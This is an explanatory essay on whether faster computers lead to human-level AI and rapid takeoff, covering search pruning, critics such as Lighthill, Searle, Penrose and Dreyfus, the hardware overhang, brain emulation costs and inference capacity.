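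A better algorithm helps more than a faster machine. Suppose White has found a move that keeps the game level, and the program then finds that Black can answer a second move by winning White's queen. It can drop the second move without looking at Black's other 34 replies, since one strong reply is enough to make that move worse than the first. This method, alpha-beta pruning, gives the same result as an exhaustive search to the same depth. It saves the most work when the program examines the best moves first. It then needs only about 2 × 35^(d/2) positions to search d plies, so the same machine can search about twice as deep, and a thousandfold gain in speed adds almost four plies instead of two.

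The table shows what this means for a computer that examines 200 million positions a second, as Deep Blue did.

| Plies | Positions, exhaustive search | Time | Positions, ideal pruning | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 0.008 seconds | 2,449 | 0.00001 seconds |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.1 hours | 3 million | 0.015 seconds |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 535 years | 3.7 billion | 18 seconds |
| 16 | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 800 million years | 4.5 trillion | 6.3 hours |

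In The New York Review of Books in 1999, John Searle repeated press accounts that Deep Blue followed the possibilities to twelve levels. Exhaustive search to that depth would have taken it more than five centuries per move. Pruning made that depth practical, although no real program prunes ideally, because that would require knowing the best moves in advance. Pruning also only postpones the problem, since at sixteen levels even ideal pruning would take hours per move.

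### Lighthill on the combinatorial explosion

This kind of growth is called a combinatorial explosion, and in the early 1970s it seriously damaged AI's reputation in Britain. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of the field. The *Lighthill Report*, by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), contains his survey and several specialists' comments on it. Researchers at Edinburgh were then pressing for a computer from the PDP-10 family, which Moravec would soon describe as a million times too slow.

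Lighthill argued that one general cause of AI's disappointments was researchers' failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the items in it grows far faster. In theorem proving, he reported, the explosion rapidly cancelled out any advantage from more powerful computers. Machines that learned to recognise the speech of new people seemed feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. Terry Winograd's much-admired program, which conversed about coloured blocks on an imaginary table, needed a large computer and was still slow. Lighthill expected the explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the same methods to a much wider subject.

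The programs that did work relied on what people knew about the problem. The best chess programs played about as well as an experienced member of an English county club. They looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula people had built from their knowledge of the game. Lighthill therefore credited the programmers with the intelligence and the computer with speed and reliability.

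Lighthill had spent two months on the subject. McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, noted that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited no specific papers. Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist, objected that Lighthill most wanted to discourage basic research into the mechanisms behind intelligent behaviour, and that the practical work would suffer without it. The council's confidence in AI still collapsed, and took almost a decade to recover.

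Lighthill was right that speed alone would not fix the theorem provers of 1972. Computer chess did better than he expected. Deep Blue beat the world champion 25 years after he wrote, by searching and scoring positions in much the way he had described. Searle reports IBM's claim that Deep Blue's scoring formula used about 8,000 factors, so people still supplied much of the intelligence. That changed in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to judge positions by playing against itself.

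### Steady gains from exponential hardware

The arithmetic of search may also explain why the ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line. Each extra ply multiplies the work by a constant factor. If computers double in speed every eighteen months, a program gains a ply every 7.7 years with exhaustive search, or every 3.8 years with ideal pruning. If each ply adds about the same number of rating points, ratings rise at a steady rate as hardware speeds up exponentially.

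The computer scientist Ed Felten, who wrote about the chess ratings for Princeton CITP in 2018, asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. He supposed that a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. A machine with an intelligence of a million would then improve only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of a thousand, because the logarithm of a million is twice that of a thousand. Over time T, intelligence would grow roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth. Felten found such diminishing returns very plausible for machine design, though he didn't claim to know that they occur. He thought that people who predict an explosion should have to show that returns don't diminish in this way.

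His comparison with chess omits the most important part of the growth claim, which is that an AI that designs better chips can then run on them. A chess program that plays better does not make its own computer faster, so chess is poor evidence about what happens when an AI's gains add to its computing resources.

### People face the same explosion

The writer Ramez Naam made a related argument against rapid takeoff. If designing a mind of intelligence N takes effort proportional to N², an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a mind only 1.41 (√2) times as intelligent as the team, or about 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could copy itself to get an equally intelligent mind. He also objected that Naam held computing power fixed, though an AI could try to get more.

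Gwern mainly argues that a hard problem is hard for people too. Complexity theory describes how the work grows as a problem gets larger. It leaves out how fast a particular machine or brain does each step, so it can't be used to predict which will be ahead. It also often concerns exact answers and worst cases, and in practice people usually need less than that. A standard example is the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the best possible length. Engineers can also change the problem. A warehouse owner who wants robots to find their way can put barcodes on the floor instead of improving the robots' vision.

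A machine also does not need a large lead on each task. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. By the Elo formula, Komodo's expected score against him is about 94 per cent, and Gwern calculates that it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. He treats the expected score as the chance of winning, though it also counts draws as half a point. Brains seem to show diminishing returns too. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse and is hardly eleven times as clever, yet humans, with 113 times as many neurons as a cat, have remade the planet.

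Gwern's reply is a good answer to the claim that the combinatorial explosion keeps machines near the human level, but it is much less useful as an argument that they will pass that level quickly. Chess programs took about 25 years to improve from county-club level to world-champion level, and progress in chip design could be equally slow even if Gwern is right.

### Software that does not follow Moore's law

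A faster computer also needs suitable software. *One Half a Manifesto*, by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), attacked the belief that the quality of computing would improve along with its quantity. Lanier wrote that before computers could design their own successors, people would have to write the software that starts the process, and he saw no evidence that they could. He called it the "Great Shame" of computer science that software hardly improved while hardware advanced quickly. He even saw a reverse Moore's law, in which programs grow slower and more bloated until they use up the added power of new machines.

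His everyday example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so he could search them. Around 1990 the job took about an hour. By 2000 it took all night, even though his laptop was far faster. One reason is that in many tasks the work grows faster than the amount of data. If the number of steps is proportional to the square of the number of files, a computer that is 100 times faster and holds 100 times as many files needs 100 times as long. Another reason was that disk capacity had grown faster than the speed at which computers could read disks.

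Lanier thought the worst problem was that software is brittle. A small error tends to break a program instead of making its result slightly worse, so programmers must get everything right, including the fit between new code and old code that somebody else wrote for another purpose. He didn't expect programs to overcome this by rewriting themselves, because in the systems he knew of, the parts that could change quickly couldn't change very much. For example, germs soon become resistant to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

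In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) invited Lanier to try working on a fifteen-year-old computer. He argued that programs were slow mainly because users kept wanting them to do more. In 1985, speech-recognition software cost $5,000, recognized 1,000 words and needed three hours of training. In 2001, it cost $50, recognized 100,000 words and needed five minutes of training. From his experience managing programmers, he estimated that their productivity doubled about every six years, compared with about every year for the price-performance of processors.

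The speech example doesn't isolate progress in software, because the programs of 2001 also ran on much faster computers. Kurzweil's estimates largely support Lanier's complaint. Over thirty years, a doubling every six years multiplies productivity by 32, while a doubling every year multiplies computing power by about a billion. Software still improves at the slower rate, so a program that is very hard but possible to write would just arrive later. Kurzweil agreed that fast enough hardware was necessary but not sufficient. He expected to get the program by studying the brain's methods and by using neural networks and other self-organising systems, which he thought would be less brittle than explicit rules.

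Lanier later refined his position in Edge's *The Central Metaphor of Everything?*, suggesting that Moore's law applies to things with simple interfaces to their surroundings and fails for things with complicated ones. This distinction fits games well, since a chess program only receives a list of pieces and squares and returns a move, while a kitchen robot has to cope with wet floors, badly closed drawers and children. It fits recent AI less well. Ordinary language has about as complicated an interface with the world as anything does, yet by 2026 trained models were answering questions in it and writing working software. Nobody had written the rules for these models line by line, so Kurzweil was right that self-organising methods could get round much of the difficulty.

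### More computing, more attempts

Fast hardware can also help people find the program. If testing an idea takes a week, a computer 1,000 times faster finishes the test in ten minutes, so a researcher could test a thousand ideas in that week. Moravec had the opposite experience with his robot vehicle. Vinge expected the software to take longer than the hardware, with many false starts and experiments along the way. He imagined researchers who are astonished when a model that had always been "catatonic" suddenly wakes up, and who protest that they were only adjusting some parameters.

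The combinatorial explosion applies to programs as well as chess moves, though, so nobody will find a mind by testing programs at random, however fast the hardware. A program is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible strings. A computer that is a thousand times faster can therefore search programs only about ten bits longer in the same time, and ten bits is little more than one typed character.

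Fast trials help when the researcher can use each result to decide what to try next. Training a neural network on examples works this way, since the computer measures the network's errors and adjusts its numbers to reduce them. The claim that computing power leads to programs therefore depends on having a method for learning from failed attempts. That method is itself an algorithm, which someone has to discover before the extra speed helps much.

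### A dog that thinks very fast

Speed may not be enough, even if the program exists and runs a thousand times too fast for anyone to keep up. Vinge illustrated this with a dog whose mind runs very fast but never reaches a human insight. He distinguished "weak" superhumanity, which is only greater speed, from a "strong" form that involves a better kind of mind. He found it hard to say what the strong form would be like, but he thought many people who speculated about superintelligence were picturing only the weak one.

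Presumably, no sequence of thoughts a dog can have leads to, say, a proof that there are infinitely many primes. A dog has no notation for stating the problem and no way to store a result for later use. Making it think a thousand times faster would shorten the time between its thoughts but wouldn't add the kinds of thought it lacks.

Whether more speed leads to better thinking depends on the program. A chess program with more time searches deeper, so it often chooses a better move. Deep Blue contained no new kind of chess idea, yet its speed took it past every human player. Extra speed improves the quality of programs like this, but because of the combinatorial explosion, large increases in speed bring only small improvements. If a program reacts to each situation in a fixed way, extra speed only shortens its reaction time.

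Humans are more like the chess program in this respect. They can set a problem aside, write things down, check their work and try another method. One could argue that this makes them general in a way that dogs are not, because a person with enough paper and patience can follow the steps of any program, even one that reasons better than they do. Gwern considers an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years. Perhaps it could understand human civilisation, but he thinks the understanding would ultimately be in the notebooks, and he wonders who would have set the ant up to use them.

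Vinge's example therefore does not weaken the speed claim for work that a human could finish given enough time. If a team needs ten years to design a processor, and spends all of it thinking, a thousandfold speedup reduces this to less than four days. But the example makes the claim much weaker for problems that people would never solve. Vinge also remarked that a mind whose capacity never grows would, after a few thousand years, look more like "a repeating tape loop than a person", so we should not expect such a mind to make progress forever. The same limit applies to his imaginary prisoner, who passes a thousand years in less than nine hours of the jailers' time, though the prisoner would probably find a way out long before becoming repetitive.

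### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle argued that no program, at any speed, is enough to produce understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. He follows the rules to match the symbols by shape and passes other symbols back. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Yet he understands no Chinese, even though he has done everything a computer running the program would do. Searle concluded that no computer understands Chinese merely because it runs the right program.

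Searle's argument distinguishes syntax, the rules for handling symbols, from semantics, what the symbols mean. A program specifies only the syntax. In an interview, Searle accepted that a machine might both compute and think, as long as something other than the computing caused the thinking. He had no objection to an artificial brain made of other materials, provided it had the same causal powers as a real one. But he thought a computer simulation of a brain doesn't produce consciousness, just as a simulation of a stomach doesn't digest pizza.

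Many critics give a response known as the systems reply. Kurzweil made it in a 1999 letter to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that the man in the room is only the central processor, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and notes. Kurzweil pointed out that he understood English even though none of his neurons did. Searle answered that the man doesn't understand because he can't get from the symbols to their meanings, and that the whole system can't either. In 1980 he had already suggested letting the man memorise the rule book and work outdoors. The man is then the entire system, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Defenders can say that the man's head now holds two sets of abilities, and that he can't report on the second. Most neutral readers would say they know of no experiment that could decide between the two sides.

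Speed matters in the dispute over the Chinese room because the room would be extremely slow. In *Letter from Hans Moravec*, Moravec (1999) estimated that the rote work would take perhaps 50,000 years, while Kurzweil spoke of millions. On Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions a second, a person carrying out one instruction a second would need about three million years to reproduce one second of a brain's activity. Our feeling that nothing in the room understands Chinese may be unreliable because such a process is so far outside our experience.

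Paul and Patricia Churchland made this point in Scientific American in January 1990 with a parody of Searle's argument. Light consists of electromagnetic waves, and a man who waves a magnet in a dark room produces such waves. The room stays dark because he waves the magnet far too slowly to make visible light, but a Victorian critic might have concluded that electromagnetic waves can't be light. Searle objected that light follows from the physical effects of the waves, while formal symbols have no physical effects of their own. He also denied relying on slowness, because a billion steps of symbol handling would still be symbol handling.

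### A chip designer that understands nothing

In his 1999 review, Searle assumed for the sake of argument that computers would do everything Kurzweil said they would, but he called these successes irrelevant to the questions about consciousness. He gave the example of a Chess Room, in which a man who has never heard of chess follows a rule book and beats people outside the room without understanding the game.

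(A post on the blog ImperialViolet (2002) raises a puzzle about this version. After enough games, the man would start to notice patterns and remember results, so at what point would he be playing chess? Chess is an awkward example for Searle, because a piece has little meaning beyond its role in the game. Chinese words refer to rivers and taxes.)

In a variant of Searle's Chinese room, the symbols going in could specify a processor and the symbols coming out could describe its layout. The man following the rules would have no idea what he was designing. If the rules were good, the factory would get a faster chip, and its owners could use it to replace the man, follow the rules more quickly, and repeat the process with the next design. The machine would not need to want better chips, since a company could order it to design them. Searle could be entirely right about understanding without making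 the growth claim any less likely.

Vinge wrote that if Searle or Penrose was right, people might fail to automate hardware design, and there might never be a singularity. He conceded more than he had to, because Searle's argument gives no reason to expect that failure. His argument bears on other questions, such as whether a person who uploads their mind to a computer would survive.

### Penrose on mathematical insight

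The physicist and mathematician Roger Penrose made a claim that, if true, would block a takeoff. He based it on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system of formal rules strong enough for basic arithmetic, a statement that means, in effect, "these rules cannot prove this statement". Proving the statement would make it false, so if the rules prove only truths, they can't prove it, and it is therefore true.

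In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose argued that a mathematician who follows this reasoning can see that the statement is true, although the rules can't prove it. The mathematician must therefore be doing something other than following those rules. The same argument works against any other set of rules proposed as a description of mathematical thinking, so Penrose concluded that mathematical insight is not computation. He suspected that the brain uses physics nobody has yet worked out, on the border between quantum theory and gravity. If so, an estimate of the brain's operations per second is meaningless for this part of thought, and hardware parity would never produce it.

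The usual reply is that the mathematician knows the statement is true only if he knows the rules are consistent. He might reasonably claim to know this for a short list of axioms. But a program that reproduced a real mathematician's thinking would be enormously complicated and would make mistakes, as mathematicians do, and nobody could verify that it never contradicts itself. Without that knowledge, the mathematician can say only that the statement is true *if* the rules are consistent, and a computer can prove this too. Turing had answered a version of the argument in 1950 by pointing out that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of such limits.

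Penrose also looked for failures in practice. In his later book *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he described a chess position in which White has far fewer pieces but is safe behind an unbroken wall of pawns. White can draw by moving the king back and forth. Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, instead used a pawn to capture a rook, which opened the wall and lost the game. The program missed what a beginner can see, but this was one program's weakness, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov three years after the book was published.

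Mathematics has since become a much more direct test. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. By 2026, AI systems were also proving results that mathematicians had not proved before. If mathematical competence needs non-computable physics, ordinary computers should have fallen well short of these results. Penrose could reply that the systems prove theorems without seeing why they are true. That would be a claim about understanding, like Searle's, and would not limit what machines can prove or design.

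### Dreyfus on know-how

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a different argument against AI, first in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and then in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that most human skill is know-how, which people learn by practice and can't state as rules. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor recommends, while an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the slope of the road without consulting a rule. A strong chess player notices a few promising moves and never considers the rest.

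According to Dreyfus, programmers could not close this gap by adding more rules. Any rule has exceptions, so a program would need further rules to recognise when the first one applies, and those rules would have exceptions too. People avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and a lifetime's familiarity with their surroundings, which let them see what matters in a situation. If he was right, running such programs on faster computers would not close the gap either.

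In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Two years later he lost to a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as AI researchers enjoyed pointing out. The program won by searching rather than by seeing the board as a player does, so the game doesn't refute his argument. But it does show that a machine can match a human skill without copying the human method, and the method doesn't matter for takeoff.

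Dreyfus agreed with Moravec that AI researchers had copied only the conscious surface of thought, but he blamed their whole approach rather than a shortage of computing power. Each was partly right. Hand-written rules did fail at vision, speech and everyday language, much as Dreyfus had predicted, and researchers made progress when they replaced the rules with large neural networks trained on examples. By the 1990s Dreyfus accepted that such networks escaped his objection to rules, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they had humanlike bodies and human needs.

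His doubt about language has not held up well. Language models have no bodies, yet they handle exceptions, hints and unfinished sentences that no programmer anticipated. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges held five-minute typed conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. When the experimenters gave GPT-4.5 a character to play, the judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. However, a five-minute conversation is weak evidence about skills that take years to learn.

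Dreyfus's argument has held up better for bodily skill. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, so computers have learned much of what the experienced driver in his example knows. But a robot that can take over the housework in an unfamiliar home has proved harder to build than a program that can discuss philosophy. This delay in robotics matters less for designing chips than for manufacturing them.

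## When software comes last: the hardware overhang

If Lanier was right to complain that software lags far behind hardware, human-level AI will come later than the parity dates suggest, but takeoff may be more abrupt when it comes. Engineers keep making better chips while programmers look for a program that works. By the time someone finds it, there may be far more computing power than it needs, and its owners could run it much faster than a human thinks, or in thousands of copies, from the first day. Writers on AI call this surplus computing power a hardware overhang.

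The size of the overhang depends on how late the program is:

overhang = 2^(delay / doubling time)

If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every eighteen months, and the program arrives fifteen years after hardware matches the brain, the money that once bought one brain's worth of computing will buy about 1,000 brains' worth.

### Late programs and sharp takeoffs

Vinge had part of this idea in 1993. He expected the software to take longer than the hardware, so he concluded that machines would probably become self-aware only on hardware substantially more powerful than a brain. He called it far-fetched that a human-level mind would run on weaker hardware and be "literally slow". He was explaining why such machines would come late, and in that passage he didn't discuss what they could do with the extra computing power.

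Bostrom expected a shorter delay. His intuition in 1998 was that neural networks and genetic algorithms would succeed within perhaps a few years of adequate hardware, which leaves little time for an overhang to build up. But he also described how one could appear after the first AI exists. The first AI might have to simulate every neuron, which would take 10¹⁷ operations per second. Programmers could later reduce this to 10¹⁴ by replacing groups of a thousand neurons with efficient modules, but they might need a working artificial brain to learn how. The supercomputer that ran one AI could then run a thousand. Bostrom added that if one AI became outstanding in some field, the others could load its synaptic weights and skip the training.

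Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, worked out the overhang argument in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg 2010). Sandberg had co-written a study of brain emulation with Bostrom two years earlier. The 2010 paper examines the standard argument from hardware, which it finds in Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge. According to this argument, processing power beyond the brain's will be cheap within a few decades, the software will probably follow within another two decades, and human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

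Sandberg summarised their reply in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). He found the hardware forecast plausible but had doubts about the software. Since 1970 computing power had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He suggested that AI might depend on rare insights that have to come one after another. In that case 10,000 people working for one year would probably achieve less than 1,000 people working for ten.

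If the software is easy to write, researchers get human-level AI as soon as they can afford the hardware to run it. The first AI takes up the largest computer its makers can pay for, leaving no room for a second copy, so the number of AIs grows only as fast as people can add hardware. If the software is hard to write, computers pass the brain's computing power and keep improving for years before anyone writes it, and whoever does can run many copies at once. Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early takeoff that begins at about the pace of Moore's law, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He thought it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

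Late software would not necessarily cause a sudden takeoff. A late program might also be inefficient, and if it needs 1,000 times the computing power estimated for the brain, it uses up fifteen years of overhang. Chips might also stop improving while programmers are still working on the software. The argument also assumes that AI remains nearly useless until the last insight arrives. If programs improve in small steps, weaker ones will already be using the computers when a human-level one arrives, and its arrival will be less of a shock.

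Sandberg worried about the sharp case because people would have little time to make the AIs docile, and because the first group to succeed would have such an advantage that it might neglect safety. He considered deliberately slowing Moore's law, but doubted anyone would want to. He also suggested speeding up brain emulation so that it might arrive while hardware was still scarce.

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, also of the Singularity Institute, said their argument did not assume that Moore's law would continue or that progress in hardware determines progress in software. Designing the first AI would take extensive research, they wrote, but making more would only require copying it, so the number of AIs could grow until they filled the available hardware. Salamon (2011) had already listed high speed and easy copying among four reasons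 to expect rapid progress after the first human-level AI. She thought speed mattered most if software was the bottleneck, as she believed most AI researchers suspected. On this view, takeoff could be rapid even if the parity claim is false, partly because a delay in software would leave more hardware for the first AIs to use.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

If nobody can work out how to write an intelligent program, engineers might copy a brain instead. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes a plan to scan a particular brain in detail and build a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. Its main hypothesis is that this requires a database of the brain's parts and their connections, and the rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next, but not an understanding of the whole brain. Engineers would still need to know which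 physical details affect how the brain works and which they can ignore.

The difficult part of emulating a brain is knowing which details matter. A program can emulate an old computer by reproducing the bits in its memory and ignoring the electric currents, because small variations in the currents don't change the bits. Sandberg and Bostrom called this *scale separation*. Turbulent fluids lack it, since tiny eddies affect large ones. If brains lacked it too, no model that left out the finest details would be an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore listed eleven possible levels of detail, from abstract modules down to quantum physics. The table gives six of them, with the number of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s chips each would need to run one human brain in real time.

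| What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | Chips per brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 1 |
| Spikes of single neurons | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Voltages and currents within each cell | 10²² | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Chemical concentrations within each cell | 10²⁵ | 1 million | 10 billion |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 100 million | 1 trillion |
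| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10²⁸ |

For voltages and currents, they divided the brain's cells into 10¹⁵ compartments and allowed 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates a second, which gives 10²² operations a second. Their figure of 10¹⁸ for spikes seems to be a slip, since the 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations and 1,000 updates a second they list multiply to 10¹⁹. They stressed that all these numbers were rough.

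At a workshop in Oxford in 2007, most of the experts polled thought that emulation would require modelling the brain at one of three levels of detail, ranging from individual spikes to chemical concentrations. Two thought it might have to start at the level of protein complexes or slightly below. The level required greatly affects the size of any overhang. A cluster that could run 1,000 brains modelled as spikes would run a single brain with detailed electrical behaviour at a tenth of human speed.

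The experts also agreed that the scan would have to resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. At that resolution, a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres contains about 1.2 × 10²¹ points. Storing one byte for each point would take 1.2 billion terabytes, or 150,000 times the memory that the finished spiking model needs. Technicians would have to preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph them with electron microscopes, and use software to follow every nerve fibre from one slice to the next. People who buy computers pay for faster chips whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain, but few customers want to scan one. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a lack of computing power for real-time simulation and a lack of money for large scanning facilities were also likely to hold the work back.

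The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who attended the workshop, thought the plan had a bigger gap. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), he said that the workshop's 2007 white paper dealt almost entirely with recording the brain's structure and did not explain how to identify what an unknown system does. An electron microscope shows a synapse's location and size but little of its chemical state. Sandberg and Bostrom's longer report lists deducing function from a scan as an open question but offers no solution.

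Later work has mostly supported Koene. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the main barrier is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms, and nobody has recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain at single-neuron resolution. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, a post announcing the report, describes a widening gap between the wiring diagrams researchers can produce and the nerve activity they can record. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* similarly separates scanning a brain from learning the rules by which its neurons compute, since even a perfect scan is useless without those rules.

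Scanning is expensive too. *Building Brains on a Computer*, by Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, cites a 2023 study by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research foundation. The study estimated that mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and paying people to correct the computer's tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. A human brain has about 1,400 times as many neurons, so at the same cost per neuron, the corrections alone would cost $10 trillion to $30 trillion. Better tracing software could cut the total cost drastically, since nearly all of it is for human labour.

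In their 2025 report, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues consider emulation increasingly plausible for animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies and bees, perhaps within the decade and for a few hundred million dollars at most. For humans, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests a few decades. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the field's goals.

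Sandberg's hope that emulation would arrive while hardware was scarce therefore looks unlikely to be met. He had recognised that a long delay in neuroscience would build up an overhang, just as a long delay in programming would. If a usable human scan appears in 2050, plenty of hardware may already be available for the first emulation, unless it turns out to need a simulation of the brain's chemistry.

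### How many copies a cluster can run

A cluster of 200,000 chips that each perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly the speed of an H100 at reduced precision, can perform 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in total. If a human-level program needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought was more likely than not enough to match the brain, the cluster can run 200,000 copies at human speed. The copies could work all 168 hours of the week, as many hours in total as 840,000 people working 40 hours each. If the program were a spiking emulation that needed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the cluster could run only 200 copies. A single emulation that needed 10²² FLOP/s would run at a fiftieth of human speed.

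The owners might prefer one mind that thinks 200,000 times as fast, but it would be hard to build. A spiking emulation updates its neurons about once per millisecond of brain time. To run 200,000 times as fast, the cluster would have to complete each update, including all the messages between chips, in 5 billionths of a second. Light travels 1.5 metres in that time, and a cluster of this size fills a large building. At 1,000 times human speed, each update can take a millionth of a second, in which light travels 300 metres, though network equipment adds further delays. An overhang made of many chips would therefore mostly provide extra copies. A mind as fast as Vinge's prisoner would need much faster components or a much more compact computer.

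The same question has a different answer for a learned model. The numbers that the computer adjusts in training are the model's parameters. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, a typical model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations. During training, the computer also has to work out how to change each parameter, which takes about twice as much again. Training on D tokens therefore costs

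training compute ≈ 6ND

while running the finished model, which people in the field call inference, costs about 2N per token. If a cluster completes the training in time T, it can perform another 6ND operations in the next period of length T. Dividing by 2N gives

tokens generated in time T ≈ 6ND / 2N = 3D.

The number of parameters cancels out, so the result is the same for large and small models. If the cluster trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, it can generate 45 trillion tokens in the next 90 days, or about 5.8 million a second. A person who talks at 150 words a minute produces a little over three tokens a second, so the cluster produces as much as about 1.7 million people talking nonstop.

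This second calculation doesn't depend on a brain estimate or a long wait for software. The surplus exists because training a model takes far more computation than using it to write a page. Even if the developer could barely afford the training, the same chips are available to run the model afterwards.

In practice the number is lower, often much lower. During training, the computer can process all the words of a document at once, but a model writes its own text one token at a time, and the chips have to read the parameters from memory again for each token. An H100 can perform roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. If each parameter takes up two bytes and needs only two operations per token, the chip has to work on about 300 conversations at once to use its full computing capacity. Each conversation also takes up memory, and as it gets longer, it needs more memory and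 more arithmetic per token beyond the 2N operations.

Many of the tokens also aren't finished work. A model that fixes a fault in a large program has to read much of the program first, and it may write pages of reasoning before it changes one line. The developer also needs chips for other purposes, such as serving paying customers and running experiments on the next model. Suppose the chips are only a third as efficient at generating text as they were in training, nine-tenths of the tokens go to reading and reasoning, and half the cluster is used for other purposes. The output then falls to about 96,000 tokens a second, or some 29,000 talkers. That is still more people than most companies employ, but they would all have the same blind spots, and the estimate is based on how fast they produce text, not how much work they complete.

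### When the chips are already busy

The usual argument against an overhang is that AI developers don't leave computers idle. They train their models on about as much hardware as they can get and use the rest to run those models for customers. The first human-level model would then resemble Sandberg's easy-software case. It would have no unused machines to take over, and every new copy would displace other useful work. More efficient programs would still free some capacity, as Bostrom's modules would, but developers find many such savings before their models reach human level and use them straight away.

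The training calculation is only part of the answer. A developer can switch a whole cluster from training a new model to running it, but the previous model was probably nearly as good and could already run in large numbers on similar hardware. Replacing a million copies of one model with a million copies of a slightly better one won't transform the world by itself. How abrupt the change is depends mainly on how much better the new model is than the previous one.

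But a small improvement can sometimes make a big difference. If a chip-design project has 100 steps that all have to be right, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes the project in 37 per cent of attempts, so engineers have to keep checking its work. A model that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time completes it in 90 per cent of attempts, and the company might leave most of the work to it. The hardware was available all along, but only the second model can use it without much help. People who expect smooth progress can reply that engineers would have been catching the first model's mistakes, so the company would already have had much of the benefit.

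The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a well-known defence of smooth progress in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that this earlier AI will already have changed the economy. Brian Tomasik, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), also expected a soft takeoff, in which many parts of society adapt to gradual improvements. He didn't rule out a harder one led by a single project, and he still held this view when he last updated the essay in 2019. Open Philanthropy's study of takeoff speeds also treats automation as gradual.

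Forethought's analysis of a software intelligence explosion is closer to the overhang view, although it does not depend on idle machines. It resembles Bostrom's point about modules, except that AI systems would find the improvements themselves.

OpenAI has used the overhang as an argument for building AI soon. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that shorter timelines would probably lead to a slower takeoff because there would be less of a compute overhang. Shulman and Sandberg had reached much the same conclusion thirteen years earlier. But a company rushing to build AI also buys more chips, which adds to the hardware available later and weakens the argument as a policy.

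The argument also bears on proposals to pause AI development. If developers stopped training larger models for five years while factories kept making chips, and computing power per dollar doubled every eighteen months, the same budget would buy ten times as much computing power for training when the pause ended. A pause that also limited chip production would leave a smaller overhang, but governments would have to restrain chipmakers as well as AI companies.

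## From brain speed to training: biological anchors

The overhang argument assumes that chips improve while people separately work out the software. Since the early 2010s, researchers have increasingly used chips to produce the software, by training neural networks on examples. Faster hardware therefore helps supply the program that McCarthy and Lanier thought was missing, which revives the parity claim in a new form. A forecaster now has to estimate how many operations it takes to train a mind, as well as how fast a computer must be to run one.

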